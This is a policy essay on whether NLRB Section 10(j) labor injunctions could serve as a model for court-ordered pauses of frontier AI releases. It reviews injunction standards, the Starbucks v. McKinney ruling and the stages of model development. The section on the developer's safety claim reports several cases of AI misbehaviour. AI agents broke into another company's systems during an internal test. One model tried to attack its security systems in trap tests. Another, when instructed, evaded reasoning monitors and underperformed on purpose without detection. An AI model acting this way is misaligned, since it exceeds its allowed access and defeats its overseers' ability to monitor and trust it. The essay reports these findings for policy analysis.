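# Section 10(j) labor injunctions as a model for court-ordered pauses of frontier AI releases

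## What an interim injunction is, and what it would stop in the case of an AI model

An injunction is a court order that requires a party to do something or to stop doing it. A court issues a preliminary injunction, also called an interim injunction, before it decides the case, and the order lasts until the decision. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or the Board) is the US government agency that decides whether employers and unions have committed unfair labor practices, and it can take years to decide a case. Since 1947, Section 10(j) of the National Labor Relations Act has let the Board ask a federal district court for temporary relief in the meantime.

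The same arrangement could apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agency that doubts a developer's assurances about a new model would ask a court to order the developer to hold it back until a body of experts decides whether the assurances are sound. The judge would decide only whether the release should wait for the experts, not whether the model is safe.

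In June 2024, the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board must meet the ordinary federal test for preliminary injunctions when it seeks one under Section 10(j), as Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues explain in *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standards To Secure Section 10(j) Relief*. The low evidentiary standard often credited to Section 10(j) is therefore no longer law.

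### Why courts act before they decide

Courts normally hear both sides' evidence and arguments before deciding what the plaintiff should get. Goldberg (2025), in *Temporary Blocks*, gives two situations in which waiting for that decision would defeat the purpose of the lawsuit: a former employee is about to reveal trade secrets that a business depends on, or someone plans to cut down an irreplaceable old tree on the property next door. Lawyers call these losses irreparable harm because a later judgment or payment could not undo them.

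The quickest remedy is a temporary restraining order. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen et al., 2026), allows a judge to issue one without hearing the other side if sworn facts show that the injury would occur before the other side could respond. An order issued this way expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period.

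Before a court grants a preliminary injunction, the party facing it must have notice and a chance to argue against it, often at a hearing that Goldberg compares to a mini trial. The injunction can then stay in force for months or even years. The losing side can appeal it right away, whereas most appeals have to wait until the case is over.

A court issues a final injunction, which lawyers usually call permanent, with its judgment. By then the plaintiff has won, so the court doesn't need to estimate who is likely to win. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the court asks whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be an inadequate remedy, where the balance of hardships lies and whether the order would hurt the public interest. A permanent injunction may still run for a fixed period, and courts can modify it later.

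### The four-factor test

Federal courts decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction using the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), which requires the plaintiff to establish four things. A dispute between neighbors from Verdict's *Primer for Non-Lawyers (And Non-Litigators) on the Nature and Process* (2025) illustrates them. A and B both claim a stand of old-growth trees on their boundary. A wants to keep the trees, while B has hired a crew to fell them and sell the lumber at a good price.

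- Likely success: A must show a good prospect of proving ownership, for instance with old deeds or a survey.
- Likely irreparable harm: A must show that without an order the trees will probably come down before trial, and that money would not replace them.
- Balance of hardships: the court compares A's loss if the crew goes ahead with B's loss if it has to wait. B might miss the high lumber price, but A can pay B the difference.
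- Public interest: the court considers people outside the quarrel. If the trees were rotten and leaning over a school path, that would count against keeping them up.

*Winter* concerned the US Navy's sonar training off southern California. Environmental groups argued that the sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement. The lower courts restricted the exercises, reasoning that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and said the harm must be likely. It then decided the dispute on the last two factors, finding that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interests. It did not rule on who was likely to win the underlying claim.

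The Court thought it relevant that the Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years and was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A new frontier model has no such record, so a lawyer asking for a pause would quote that line. But the Court was discussing a statute meant to make agencies gather information before they act, and it did not say that a plaintiff facing a new activity could win an injunction by showing less.

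### The sliding scale

Judges disagree about whether a plaintiff must satisfy each of the four factors separately. Under a "sliding scale", a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on another. In the Verdict example, A has only a 35% chance of proving ownership, yet the court probably should protect the trees, since A's loss would be much harder to repair than B's. If the judge weights each side's unrepaired loss by that side's chance of winning the case, 35% is enough whenever A's unrepaired loss would be more than about 1.9 times B's (65 divided by 35).

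The leading defense of this approach after *Winter* is *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. The US Forest Service had approved logging on about 1,650 acres of burned forest in Montana. An environmental group asked for a preliminary injunction, which the district court refused in a brief order on August 14, 2009. Logging began a week later, and loggers finished about 49% of the planned work before winter stopped them. The appeals court reversed the refusal the following June, too late to save the trees already cut.

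The Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff who raises "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction without showing that it will probably win, if the balance of hardships tips sharply its way and it fully meets the other two factors. Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit had similarly written that a plaintiff can get an injunction with a weaker case when the order would prevent more net harm. The Second Circuit also kept its flexible test, while the Fourth Circuit read *Winter* as abolishing its own. *Preliminary Injunctions* (2023), a survey in the Houston Law Review, reports that the Tenth Circuit has rejected the serious-questions test but is divided internally, and that the First Circuit avoided the issue in 2021.

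The place of filing therefore matters, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, inside the Ninth Circuit. The sliding scale is of limited help with AI, though, because it relaxes only what the plaintiff must show about the law. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely, as *Winter* requires. With a frontier model, the greatest doubt is often about the harm. A 5% chance of disaster may be alarming, but it is hard to call that disaster likely.

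### The bond and the status quo

An interim order can turn out to be wrong, so Rule 65(c) requires the party asking for one to put up money as a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper, to compensate the other side if it was wrongly restrained. A would post enough to cover B's lost lumber profits. The rule exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies. A private group seeking to hold back a commercial AI model might therefore face a very large bond. A federal agency would post nothing, so a developer that lost months of sales to a mistaken order would have no bond to claim against.

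Courts often say that an interim order preserves the status quo, usually meaning the last state of affairs before the dispute began. Verdict points out that the phrase is ambiguous. In the boundary-line dispute, the status quo could be that the trees are standing or that B's crew is booked to remove them. The same ambiguity arises with a frontier model. Before launch, the developer can say that the status quo includes the planned release date, and the agency can say that nobody outside the company has the model yet. After launch, the developer can point to the customers already using it. Verdict suggests that judges would do better to ask how to limit the harm each side may do to the other while the case goes on.

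### Where an order could stop a model

A frontier model passes through several stages, and a statute would have to specify which ones an order pauses. Most of these stages were stopped or restricted in at least one case in 2026, nearly always voluntarily.

Training is the first stage an injunction could pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A pause at this stage is easy to reverse because the developer keeps the partly trained model and can resume later, though it loses time and money.

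The next stage is internal use, when a company's own staff and automated systems work with a model that outsiders cannot reach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also announced a halt to some internal activities with an upcoming model, Astra, that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. During an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents had already broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. A developer can end internal use quickly, but it cannot undo an intrusion, and an order that covered only release would not have prevented this one.

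Release begins with limited access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of its hacking ability, the first time an AI company had done this with a new model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two months later the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. A release is still fairly easy to reverse at this stage, because the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer knows who its customers are.

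General release through a paid service is harder to reverse. The developer can switch the service off, but users will still know about the software flaws they found with it, and businesses that have come to depend on it will suffer from losing it. Holding a model back just before general release does much less harm to everyone except the developer. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at this point in September 2026, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in the words Ray (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

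Publication of the weights, the numbers that make up the model, is the one stage that no court can undo, so an order against it is useful only if it comes first. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it, copy it and alter it. A judge could order the developer to take the file down, but under Rule 65(d) an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, employees and agents, and others acting in concert with them who have actual notice of it. It would not bind a stranger who already had a copy.

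### What a developer's safety claim contains

The experts in the proposed scheme would judge a safety claim, which is a developer's statement, with supporting tests, that a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. OpenAI's safety claim for GPT-6 Astra, made in September 2026, has four parts.

The first is a framework of thresholds that the company writes for itself. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI may still release a model that reaches the threshold, but it must have stronger safeguards.

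Capability tests then show which level the model has reached. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that it was. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected the benchmark was contaminated, so it built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on those, Astra found and exploited two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

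Once the danger was established, the claim depended on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

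The last part is a published report, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out on September 3 with a longer "system card" and includes findings that count against the company. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI stressed that this happened largely under instruction and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The finding still matters to a reviewer because a capability test is weaker evidence if the model can hide its abilities.

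Much of this evidence shows that Astra behaves better than Sol, but not whether it behaves well enough. The model refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, which left about one in twelve for the other layers of defense to stop. OpenAI applied its own framework to tests that were largely its own and judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It had promised to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model as well, but the company still decided whether to release it.

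Any agency that disagreed would have had little time to act. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold and published the full safety claim on September 3, the day it launched the model. The launch was limited at first to a set of organizations, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get access "in the coming days". Two days is enough time to ask for a restraining order, which would add another 14, but hardly enough to prepare for a contested hearing on a preliminary injunction. An agency would have had longer only if the law had required OpenAI to hand over its evidence before the launch.

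## Section 10(j) in practice, 1947 to 2024

Congress faced a similar timing problem in 1947. Board cases took so long that an employer or union could often get what it wanted before anyone ordered it to stop, and the Board's final order would then change little. The NLRB's *Section 10(j) Manual* (2020) traces the provision to that concern, citing the Senate's report on the 1947 bill.

The usual example is an employer that fires the workers leading a union drive. Years later the Board may order the company to rehire them with back pay, but by then they may have found other jobs, and their former colleagues may have stopped going to union meetings because they feared being fired too. The Board therefore uses Section 10(j) to seek the workers' reinstatement while the drive can still be saved. It does not seek back pay under Section 10(j), because the company can still pay the lost wages after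 the Board's order.

The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 set a general rule against federal injunctions in labor disputes that did not involve fraud or violence, as *Labor Law Labor Management Relations Act Extent of Discretion*, an early comment in the Michigan Law Review, explains. Congress made an exception in Section 10(j), which allows courts to grant injunctions, but only when the Board asks. A union or an employer can urge the Board to seek an injunction but cannot apply for one under Section 10(j).

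The statute lets the Board, "upon issuance of a complaint", ask a federal district court for temporary relief. After notifying the other side, the court may grant "such temporary relief or restraining order as it deems just and proper". Congress did not define "just and proper" or specify how strong the Board's case had to be, so judges had to decide, and they reached different answers.

### From charge to injunction

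The process starts when someone files a charge with one of the Board's regional offices. The statute (official text on GovInfo) normally requires filing within six months of the conduct. The regional director investigates and hears from both sides. The director dismisses the charge if the evidence is too weak, according to the NLRB's 2024 Supreme Court *Brief for the Respondent*. If the charge appears to have merit and the parties do not settle, the director issues a complaint, which begins a trial within the agency.

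The Board can go to court only after a complaint has been issued, and it can ask the judge to act only on violations that the complaint alleges. Its staff start earlier. Under the manual, they consider an injunction with every new charge and notify both sides as soon as one becomes a possibility. They also look for evidence that waiting would do lasting damage, such as fewer workers signing union cards, lower attendance at meetings, or employees saying they fear for their jobs. Labor lawyers call this effect "chill".

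A regional office that wants an injunction has 14 days after deciding that the charge has merit to send its recommendation to Washington. The General Counsel, who heads the agency's prosecuting side, reviews it and, if persuaded, asks the Board's members to authorize a petition. The regional office should file within two business days of hearing that they have authorized it, and it keeps trying to settle in the meantime. The agency set these deadlines itself because the statute gives Section 10(j) cases no special priority.

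The Board often asks the district judge to decide the injunction request from sworn written statements, or from the transcript of the agency's trial if that trial has already happened. The employer can file its own statements. Some judges insist on hearing witnesses.

Under Section 10(j), judges have ordered companies to reinstate fired employees, bargain with a union, and restore operations they had closed or moved. If a company is selling a factory it allegedly shut to get rid of a union, the Board can ask the judge to stop the sale so that the Board can still order the factory reopened later. Unions face these orders too, for example over picket-line violence or a hospital strike that began without the required notice.

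Many of these orders undo something that has already happened, because the "status quo" they protect is the position before the alleged violation. A fired worker, for example, goes back to work. An AI law on the same terms could require a developer to delay a release or to switch off a paid service that has already launched.

While the injunction is in force, the agency's case continues. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, which either side can challenge before the Board. The injunction ends automatically when the Board issues its final order. If the employer still refuses to comply, the Board has to ask a federal appeals court to enforce that order, and it can seek further temporary relief there under Section 10(e).

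### The reasonable-cause test

Before 2024, many courts asked the Board whether there was reasonable cause to believe that someone had committed an unfair labor practice and whether an injunction was "just and proper."

The Board could easily meet its burden on the first question. The Sixth Circuit called that burden "relatively insubstantial", the Third Circuit described a "low threshold of proof", and the Fifth Circuit required only that the Board's theories of law and fact be "not insubstantial and frivolous".

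The Second Circuit told district judges to be "hospitable" to the regional director's legal views, "however novel", and to accept them unless convinced that they were wrong.

Judges were supposed to accept the regional director's account of the facts if it fell "within the range of rationality", and not to decide which witnesses were telling the truth. An employer whose witness contradicted the Board's had therefore shown only that the evidence conflicted, which was for the Board to resolve. In a 1994 case against La Siesta Foods, a Kansas company, the judge considered the evidence "in substantial dispute" but read it in the Board's favor and found reasonable cause.

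An appeals court could overrule a judge who demanded more. In 1984, the Third Circuit held that a district court had committed reversible error by finding no reasonable cause (Counsel Stack, *Opinion of the Court*).

The second question was whether the Board's final order would still do any good without an immediate injunction. The Sixth Circuit required the Board to show a "reasonable apprehension" that events might nullify that order. The Fifth Circuit was stricter, requiring that the violations and the harm be "concrete and egregious, or otherwise exceptional". It also required that the harm not have already fully occurred, because an injunction would then come too late to help. Courts also disagreed about proof. Some would infer that firing a prominent union supporter had chilled support for the union, while others required evidence that colleagues had actually backed away from it.

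An employer therefore had a better chance of winning on the second question than on the first, at least in the Fifth Circuit. But the second question was mostly about harm to the union and to the Board's powers. The Fourth Circuit, which used the four-factor test instead, criticized the Sixth Circuit's approach for giving too little weight to the harm an injunction might do to the employer and the public.

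### Which courts used which test

The groups in this table come from the NLRB's *Section 10(j) Injunctions*, a report on how often the Board won. The descriptions of the first hurdle come from court decisions quoted in the Board's manual.

| Test | Federal appeals circuits | What the Board had to show about the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part (reasonable cause, just and proper) | Third, Fifth, Sixth, Tenth, Eleventh | A "relatively insubstantial" burden (Sixth) |
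| Four-part (the ordinary four factors) | Fourth, Seventh, Eighth, Ninth | A "better than negligible" chance of success (Seventh) |
| Hybrid | First, Second | A position "fairly supported" by the evidence (First) |

Courts using the hybrid test asked about reasonable cause first, then used the four factors to decide whether an injunction was just and proper. The boundaries between the tests were not sharp. The Board's manual counts the First Circuit in one place among the courts that had stopped treating reasonable cause as the limit of the inquiry, but elsewhere describes it as still asking about reasonable cause.

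The groups differed less than their names suggest. The Seventh Circuit used a four-part test but accepted a "better than negligible" chance of success, well short of the likely success that *Winter* requires. The Ninth Circuit accepted "some evidence" and "an arguable legal theory". Both courts reasoned that a judge should not ask for much at the start because the Board would decide the underlying case and appeals courts would later defer to its decision.

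Courts that used the four-part test could be stricter about harm. The Eighth Circuit looked at irreparable harm first. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit threw out an injunction against Nexstar Broadcasting because the district judge had presumed irreparable harm without considering the facts.

In December 2023 the Board told the Supreme Court that the differences between the courts were "essentially terminological rather than substantive", according to Law360's *NLRB Director Tells U.S. High Court Injunctive Relief Standard Needs No Review* (2023). In a Michigan Law Review note, *Deconstructing "Just and Proper"*, Briggs took the split more seriously and argued that all courts should ask whether an injunction was needed to preserve the Board's power to provide a remedy.

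The Board's results give some support to its view. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the NLRB's General Counsel wrote that the Board had done at least as well in circuits that used the four-part test as in those that used the two-part test. But the Board counts an injunction as a success even if the judge grants only part of what it asked for. It also chooses which cases to bring, and may choose more carefully where the test looks harder. The four-part courts often applied a diluted version of the first factor, so the Board's record there is weak evidence of how it would fare under the undiluted test.

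### Section 10(l) and the missing words

The phrase "reasonable cause" comes from a companion provision, Section 10(l), and does not appear in Section 10(j). Section 10(l) covers certain kinds of union misconduct, mainly secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures a business outside the dispute to stop dealing with the employer, and picketing to make an employer recognize a union.

Section 10(l) gives the agency much less choice than Section 10(j). *Use of court orders*, J. J. Keller's guide for employers, notes that the agency must go to court under Section 10(l) if its investigation gives it reasonable cause to believe the charge is true and a complaint should issue. Under Section 10(j), the Board can find a violation serious and still decide not to seek an injunction.

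The words "reasonable cause to believe" in Section 10(l) determine when the agency must file, not whether the judge should grant an injunction. The judge is to grant whatever relief is "just and proper", as under Section 10(j). Courts nevertheless used "reasonable cause" as a test for granting injunctions under both provisions, and the Board's manual describes the legal analysis as basically the same. The First Circuit's rule that the Board's legal theory need only be "not without substance", for instance, comes from a Section 10(l) case.

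The low standard was vulnerable because Congress had used the phrase in one provision and left it out of the other, and even where it appears, it is an instruction to the agency. A legislature that wanted judges to accept a weaker showing from an AI regulator would be safer writing that standard into the statute as an instruction to judges.

### How often the Board used it

Section 10(j) cases are rare. The NLRB's *10(j) Injunctions*, a running list of cases in which the Board has authorized a petition, has 17 entries for 2023, seven of them against Starbucks. In the spring 2024 version of the list, eight of the 17 cases had settled, five of them before the Board filed anything in court. A judge had granted one injunction in part, and the other eight cases were still marked "Seeking Injunction".

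Settlements were also common in other years. Nearly half of the cases since 2010 had settled, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2024), which the business federation and two other employer groups filed in support of Starbucks. An earlier edition of the Board's manual described Section 10(j) injunctions as "a strong catalyst for settlement". The Chamber saw the settlements as a sign of pressure, because an employer that expected to lose under a low standard had good reason to settle whatever the merits of its case. Both accounts fit the figures, which do not show how many of the settled charges were sound.

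Judges did sometimes refuse. The NLRB's entries for October 2015 include a denial in a case against Arlington Metals Corporation.

Employers also complained that the Board was using the power more. Judge Chad Readler of the Sixth Circuit wrote in 2023, in the Memphis Starbucks case, that the Board was using Section 10(j) more than six times as often as before. Part of the recent activity came from one broad dispute. By spring 2024 the Board had sought 12 injunctions against Starbucks within two years, as a union campaign spread to hundreds of its stores.

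### The argument over the low standard

The government's 2024 brief defends the deference courts gave the Board. In an ordinary lawsuit, the judge who grants a preliminary injunction will later decide the case, so it makes sense for the judge to ask who is likely to win. In a Section 10(j) case, the Board will decide the merits, and an appeals court must accept its findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. A district judge who examined the merits in full would be doing the Board's job, on less evidence than the Board will have.

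The government also pointed to the screening that comes before a petition. Before a judge sees the case, the regional director investigates it, the General Counsel reviews it and the Board authorizes the request. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson later called this process "strikingly deliberate", as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Traditional Four-Part Preliminary Injunction Standard Applies* reports. The small number of authorizations supports her, since an agency that brings 17 cases in a year is probably not sending every plausible charge to court.

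Finally, a thorough inquiry takes time, and the provision exists to prevent delay. If the judge held a full trial on whether the employer broke the law, the union drive might collapse before the judge decided.

Employers replied that the screening was one-sided because the Board's members authorize the petition and later decide whether the employer broke the law. If a judge defers to the Board because it will decide the case, the employer has to persuade the same body that authorized the petition. The AI scheme outlined earlier would be less open to this objection if the agency requesting a pause were independent of the experts reviewing the safety claim.

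The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that courts were deferring to the Board on the law, the facts and the balance of harms. It considered deference on the facts the hardest to justify, because when the Board seeks an injunction it has made no findings and has only allegations that have not been tested at a trial.

Employers could also find it hard to get the evidence they needed to answer the allegations. In one dispute, the Board's General Counsel opposed all of Starbucks' requests for evidence. When the court let the company's subpoenas stand, the General Counsel charged that they were an unfair labor practice, and an administrative law judge agreed.

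A New Jersey case against IBN Construction shows how a court could issue an injunction in error. The Board alleged that the company had given union supporters worse assignments and fired some of them. IBN offered evidence that the assignments were comparable and that the workers it fired had missed several days in a row. In 2022 the district judge acknowledged that IBN's argument about the assignments had some weight, but issued the whole injunction because the Board had met its "relatively low burden of proof".

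In April 2023 an administrative law judge found that the Board had not proved its claim about the assignments. The Board then told the appeals court it no longer wanted to defend the injunction's cease-and-desist order against IBN. By then the company had paid for a full round of appeal briefs, and it had no bond to claim against.

The Chamber argued that the Board would have lost under the four-factor test. That is plausible for the claim about the assignments, but the Chamber itself described IBN as only partially vindicated. The case is good evidence that judges were issuing orders broader than the proof supported. It doesn't show how often that happened, or how many union drives would have failed if judges had waited for better proof.

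In *El Paso Disposal*, a 2010 Fifth Circuit case, the courts ordered a company to take back employees it had dismissed many months earlier, and newly hired workers lost their jobs as a result. The Chamber also objected that the appeals court never weighed this disruption. Under the four-factor test, a judge would have had to consider it when balancing the harms.

### Who controls the clock

An interim order does more damage the longer it lasts, and the Board largely determines when it ends. Starbucks' *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2024) makes this a central complaint, objecting that the company would be bound by an injunction based on unproven violations until the agency finished "years-long in-house proceedings". The Chamber added that the Board has no incentive to hurry once it has its injunction.

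The Board's list of cases gives the date of each authorization but not the dates of the original charge and the final decision, so it doesn't show how long a typical case took. Judge Readler wrote that the Board often needed a year to resolve a complaint, and months more to close the matter. In the Memphis Starbucks case, a judge issued an injunction in 2022, and the Board had still not decided the charges by spring 2024.

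The Board could also be slow to go to court. In a 2012 case in New Mexico, a judge ordered the grocery chain Albertson's to reinstate an employee nearly a year and a half after the firing, and excused the Board's delay out of deference to the agency. Such a long delay weakens the case for an emergency order. In its manual, the Board warns staff that the situation may have changed so much by then that an injunction would achieve no more than the final order.

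The government answered that the system already had safeguards. The Board's rules require it to expedite a case once a judge has granted an injunction, and either side can ask the judge to modify the order if circumstances change. But the duty to expedite has no deadline, and it applied in the Memphis case.

Courts in the Third Circuit went further and routinely limited Section 10(j) injunctions to six months. Such a limit matters most when the standard of proof is low. It requires the agency to return to court if it wants more time and explain why it has not yet decided the case.

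## Starbucks v. McKinney: the Supreme Court ends the lower standard

The case that ended the reasonable-cause test began at a Starbucks café in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2022, employees organizing a union let television crews in after hours to cover their campaign. Starbucks fired seven of them, saying the visit had created safety risks. The workers filed charges with the Board, alleging the company had really fired them for organizing.

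The Board issued a complaint and authorized its regional director, Kathleen McKinney, to ask a federal district court in Tennessee for an injunction reinstating the workers. Judge Lipman granted it in part on August 18, 2022. She found the Board's legal theory "substantial and not frivolous" and the facts consistent with it, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney ex rel. NLRB* (2024). She also found that the firings would chill support for the union.

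The agency's judge did not rule on the charges until the day the Sixth Circuit heard Starbucks' appeal, when he found for the Board on some charges but not others. The Sixth Circuit said it did not have to defer to him and affirmed the injunction in 2023, using the two-part test.

The Supreme Court took the case to settle which test applied, and on June 13, 2024, it ruled for Starbucks. All nine justices agreed that the Board must meet the four-factor test. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* records that seven of them, including Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion. The Court did not decide whether Starbucks had broken the law, and it sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider the injunction under the four-factor test.

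### Justice Thomas's argument

Injunctions belong to equity, the branch of English and American law in which judges use their discretion to order people to act, usually because money would not be enough. Thomas began with a "strong presumption" that when Congress lets courts grant such orders, it expects them to follow equity's traditional principles. For preliminary injunctions, those principles are the four factors in *Winter*. Courts must apply them "absent a clear command from Congress" to do something else (quoted in Skadden's *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standard*, 2024).

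Thomas then asked whether "just and proper" was such a command. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *SCOTUS Confirms the Proper Standard for Injunctive Relief Under the NLRA*, the Court looked at what the two words meant around 1947 and found nothing that suggested a different test. Thomas read the phrase as a reference to the discretion judges already had. Mann's *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute* notes that he contrasted it with several statutes in which Congress had plainly changed the usual rules, including a provision of the National Labor Relations Act itself.

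The Board also argued that district judges should defer to it because the Act assigns it to decide these cases. Thomas answered that the Board has not decided anything when it asks for an injunction. At that point the judge has only "the preliminary legal and factual views of the Board's in-house attorneys", which Thomas called a "convenient litigating position".

He objected most strongly to how little the old test required on the merits. If judges asked only for a plausible theory and ignored conflicting law and facts, he wrote, "it is hard to imagine how the Board could lose". He also said the old test made the court "more a spectator than a referee", a phrase he took from Judge Readler's separate opinion in the Sixth Circuit.

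### Justice Jackson's separate opinion

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the majority that the four factors apply and that the lower courts should reconsider the injunction. She disagreed about how closely a judge should examine the first factor, likely success. Early in the twentieth century, federal judges often used injunctions to break strikes and unions. Congress responded by limiting judges' power in labor disputes and giving the main role to the Board. Jackson thought judges should keep that history in mind when they use their discretion.

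She also agreed with the government's main reasons for deference. A judge weighing likely success under Section 10(j) is predicting the Board's decision, not his or her own, and courts will later have only a limited role in reviewing that decision. The Board also screens petitions rigorously: in fiscal 2023, it received 19,869 charges, issued 743 complaints and authorized 14 petitions. (The 17 authorizations mentioned earlier are for the calendar year.)

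She concluded that the inquiry into likely success should be "far less searching than normal". The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that had filed a brief supporting the Board, similarly criticized the majority for overlooking Congress's choice to give the Board, not the courts, primary authority over labor disputes.

### How well the two opinions hold up

Thomas has the better argument about the text. Even Jackson accepted that nothing in the wording of Section 10(j) replaces the ordinary test.

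Thomas's remark that the Board could hardly lose fits the results less well. By Seyfarth Shaw's figures, over the ten years before the ruling the Board won 67.7% of its cases in circuits that used the two-part test, and only 33% in the Fifth Circuit. It won more often in the four-factor circuits (73.5%) and the hybrid ones (80.6%). But Thomas was talking about the merits, and overall win rates don't measure how easy that step was, because an employer could still win on whether an injunction was "just and proper".

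Jackson's screening figures show that the Board rarely files petitions, but not that the petitions it files are well founded. The Board chooses cases partly because they are urgent, and in the Memphis case its own judge rejected some of the charges. Her point about prediction is stronger, because a judge has to know whose decision to predict and Thomas's opinion gives little guidance on that. The Sixth Circuit had to resolve the question two years later.

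Thomas's reasoning applies to the views of the Board's lawyers. It also leaves open how courts should treat petitions that reach them after an administrative law judge has heard witnesses and written a decision. This had happened in 10 of the 31 cases that district courts decided on the merits between 2019 and 2023. The Harvard comment argues that courts can still give weight to those decisions, because an administrative law judge's findings are neither a litigating position nor a final ruling.

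The same distinction would matter for AI. An agency's lawyers would have trouble persuading a judge to trust their opinion of a model. The judge would probably give more weight to a preliminary written finding by the experts reviewing the developer's safety claim, made after they had heard from the developer. But the experts would need time to write it, and the model might already be on sale.

### What courts have done since

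Three federal appeals courts ruled on Section 10(j) injunctions between the decision and May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Partisan Lines Emerge as Circuit Courts Tackle NLRB’s Power* (2026). The Board won in two of them.

The Ninth Circuit already used a four-factor test. In September 2025, it applied that test in an unpublished decision affirming an injunction and did not cite *Starbucks*.

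The second win was the Second Circuit's *Poor v. Parking Systems Plus, Inc.* (2025). Parking Systems took over the valet parking at Stony Brook Hospital, on Long Island, in December 2023. The previous contractor's attendants had a union. Parking Systems encouraged them to apply but hired none of them, even while advertising for staff. A district judge refused the Board's petition in a four-sentence order, saying that the Board had shown no irreparable harm and had waited about eight months to ask.

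Two months later, an administrative law judge found that the company had turned the attendants away because of their union. In December 2025, the Second Circuit relied on his findings, including his view of which witness was telling the truth, and told the district court to issue the injunction. By then, two years had passed since the takeover, and most of the attendants had found other work.

The Board's loss came in the Sixth Circuit's *Kerwin v. Trinity Health Grand Haven Hospital* (2026), and Judge Readler wrote the opinion. Employees at a Michigan hospital had voted 89 to 66 to keep their union. The day before the Board announced the result, the hospital received a petition against the union with 94 signatures and stopped recognizing the union. None of the signatures were dated, 45 were on pages that did not say what the petition was for, and 60 came from an earlier petition.

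The Sixth Circuit first had to define success on the merits, the question Jackson had raised. It decided that the Board's case must be likely to succeed before the Board itself and then before the appeals court that would enforce its order. Appeals courts no longer defer to the Board on what the statute means, so the court gave no weight to the Board's rule that an election result overrides a later petition. It agreed that the Board would probably win, because the petition was so poor.

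The injunction failed because the Board did not prove irreparable harm. Judges had often inferred that support for a union will fall when an employer refuses to bargain. The Sixth Circuit required direct evidence of harm that was "both certain and immediate". The Board had evidence of lower attendance at union meetings and a sworn statement from the union's president about falling support. Proskauer's *The Starbucks Effect* explains that the court found this insufficient and said back pay could make up for any unlawful changes to working conditions. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits still accept the inference that a refusal to bargain reduces union support.

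The Sixth Circuit also counted a delay of about four months against the Board. In June 2026, the Board asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Frantz Ward's *NLRB Petitions 6th Circuit for Rehearing En Banc Regarding Injunction Standard* (2026). The court refused on July 2, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Federal Court Raises Bar for NLRB Injunctions* (2026).

Under these rulings, the Board can strengthen its case on the merits by waiting for an administrative law judge to rule, but in the Sixth Circuit the delay may lead a court to deny the injunction. An AI regulator would face the same choice, but it might have only days between seeing a developer's evidence and the launch.

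*Kerwin* would make harm even harder to prove for an AI regulator than for the Board. The Sixth Circuit would not infer the usual effects of a refusal to bargain, even though the Board has handled such refusals for decades. A regulator asking for a pause would have to predict what a new model might do when strangers use it, and few experts would call the predicted harm certain.

### Win rates and the number of petitions

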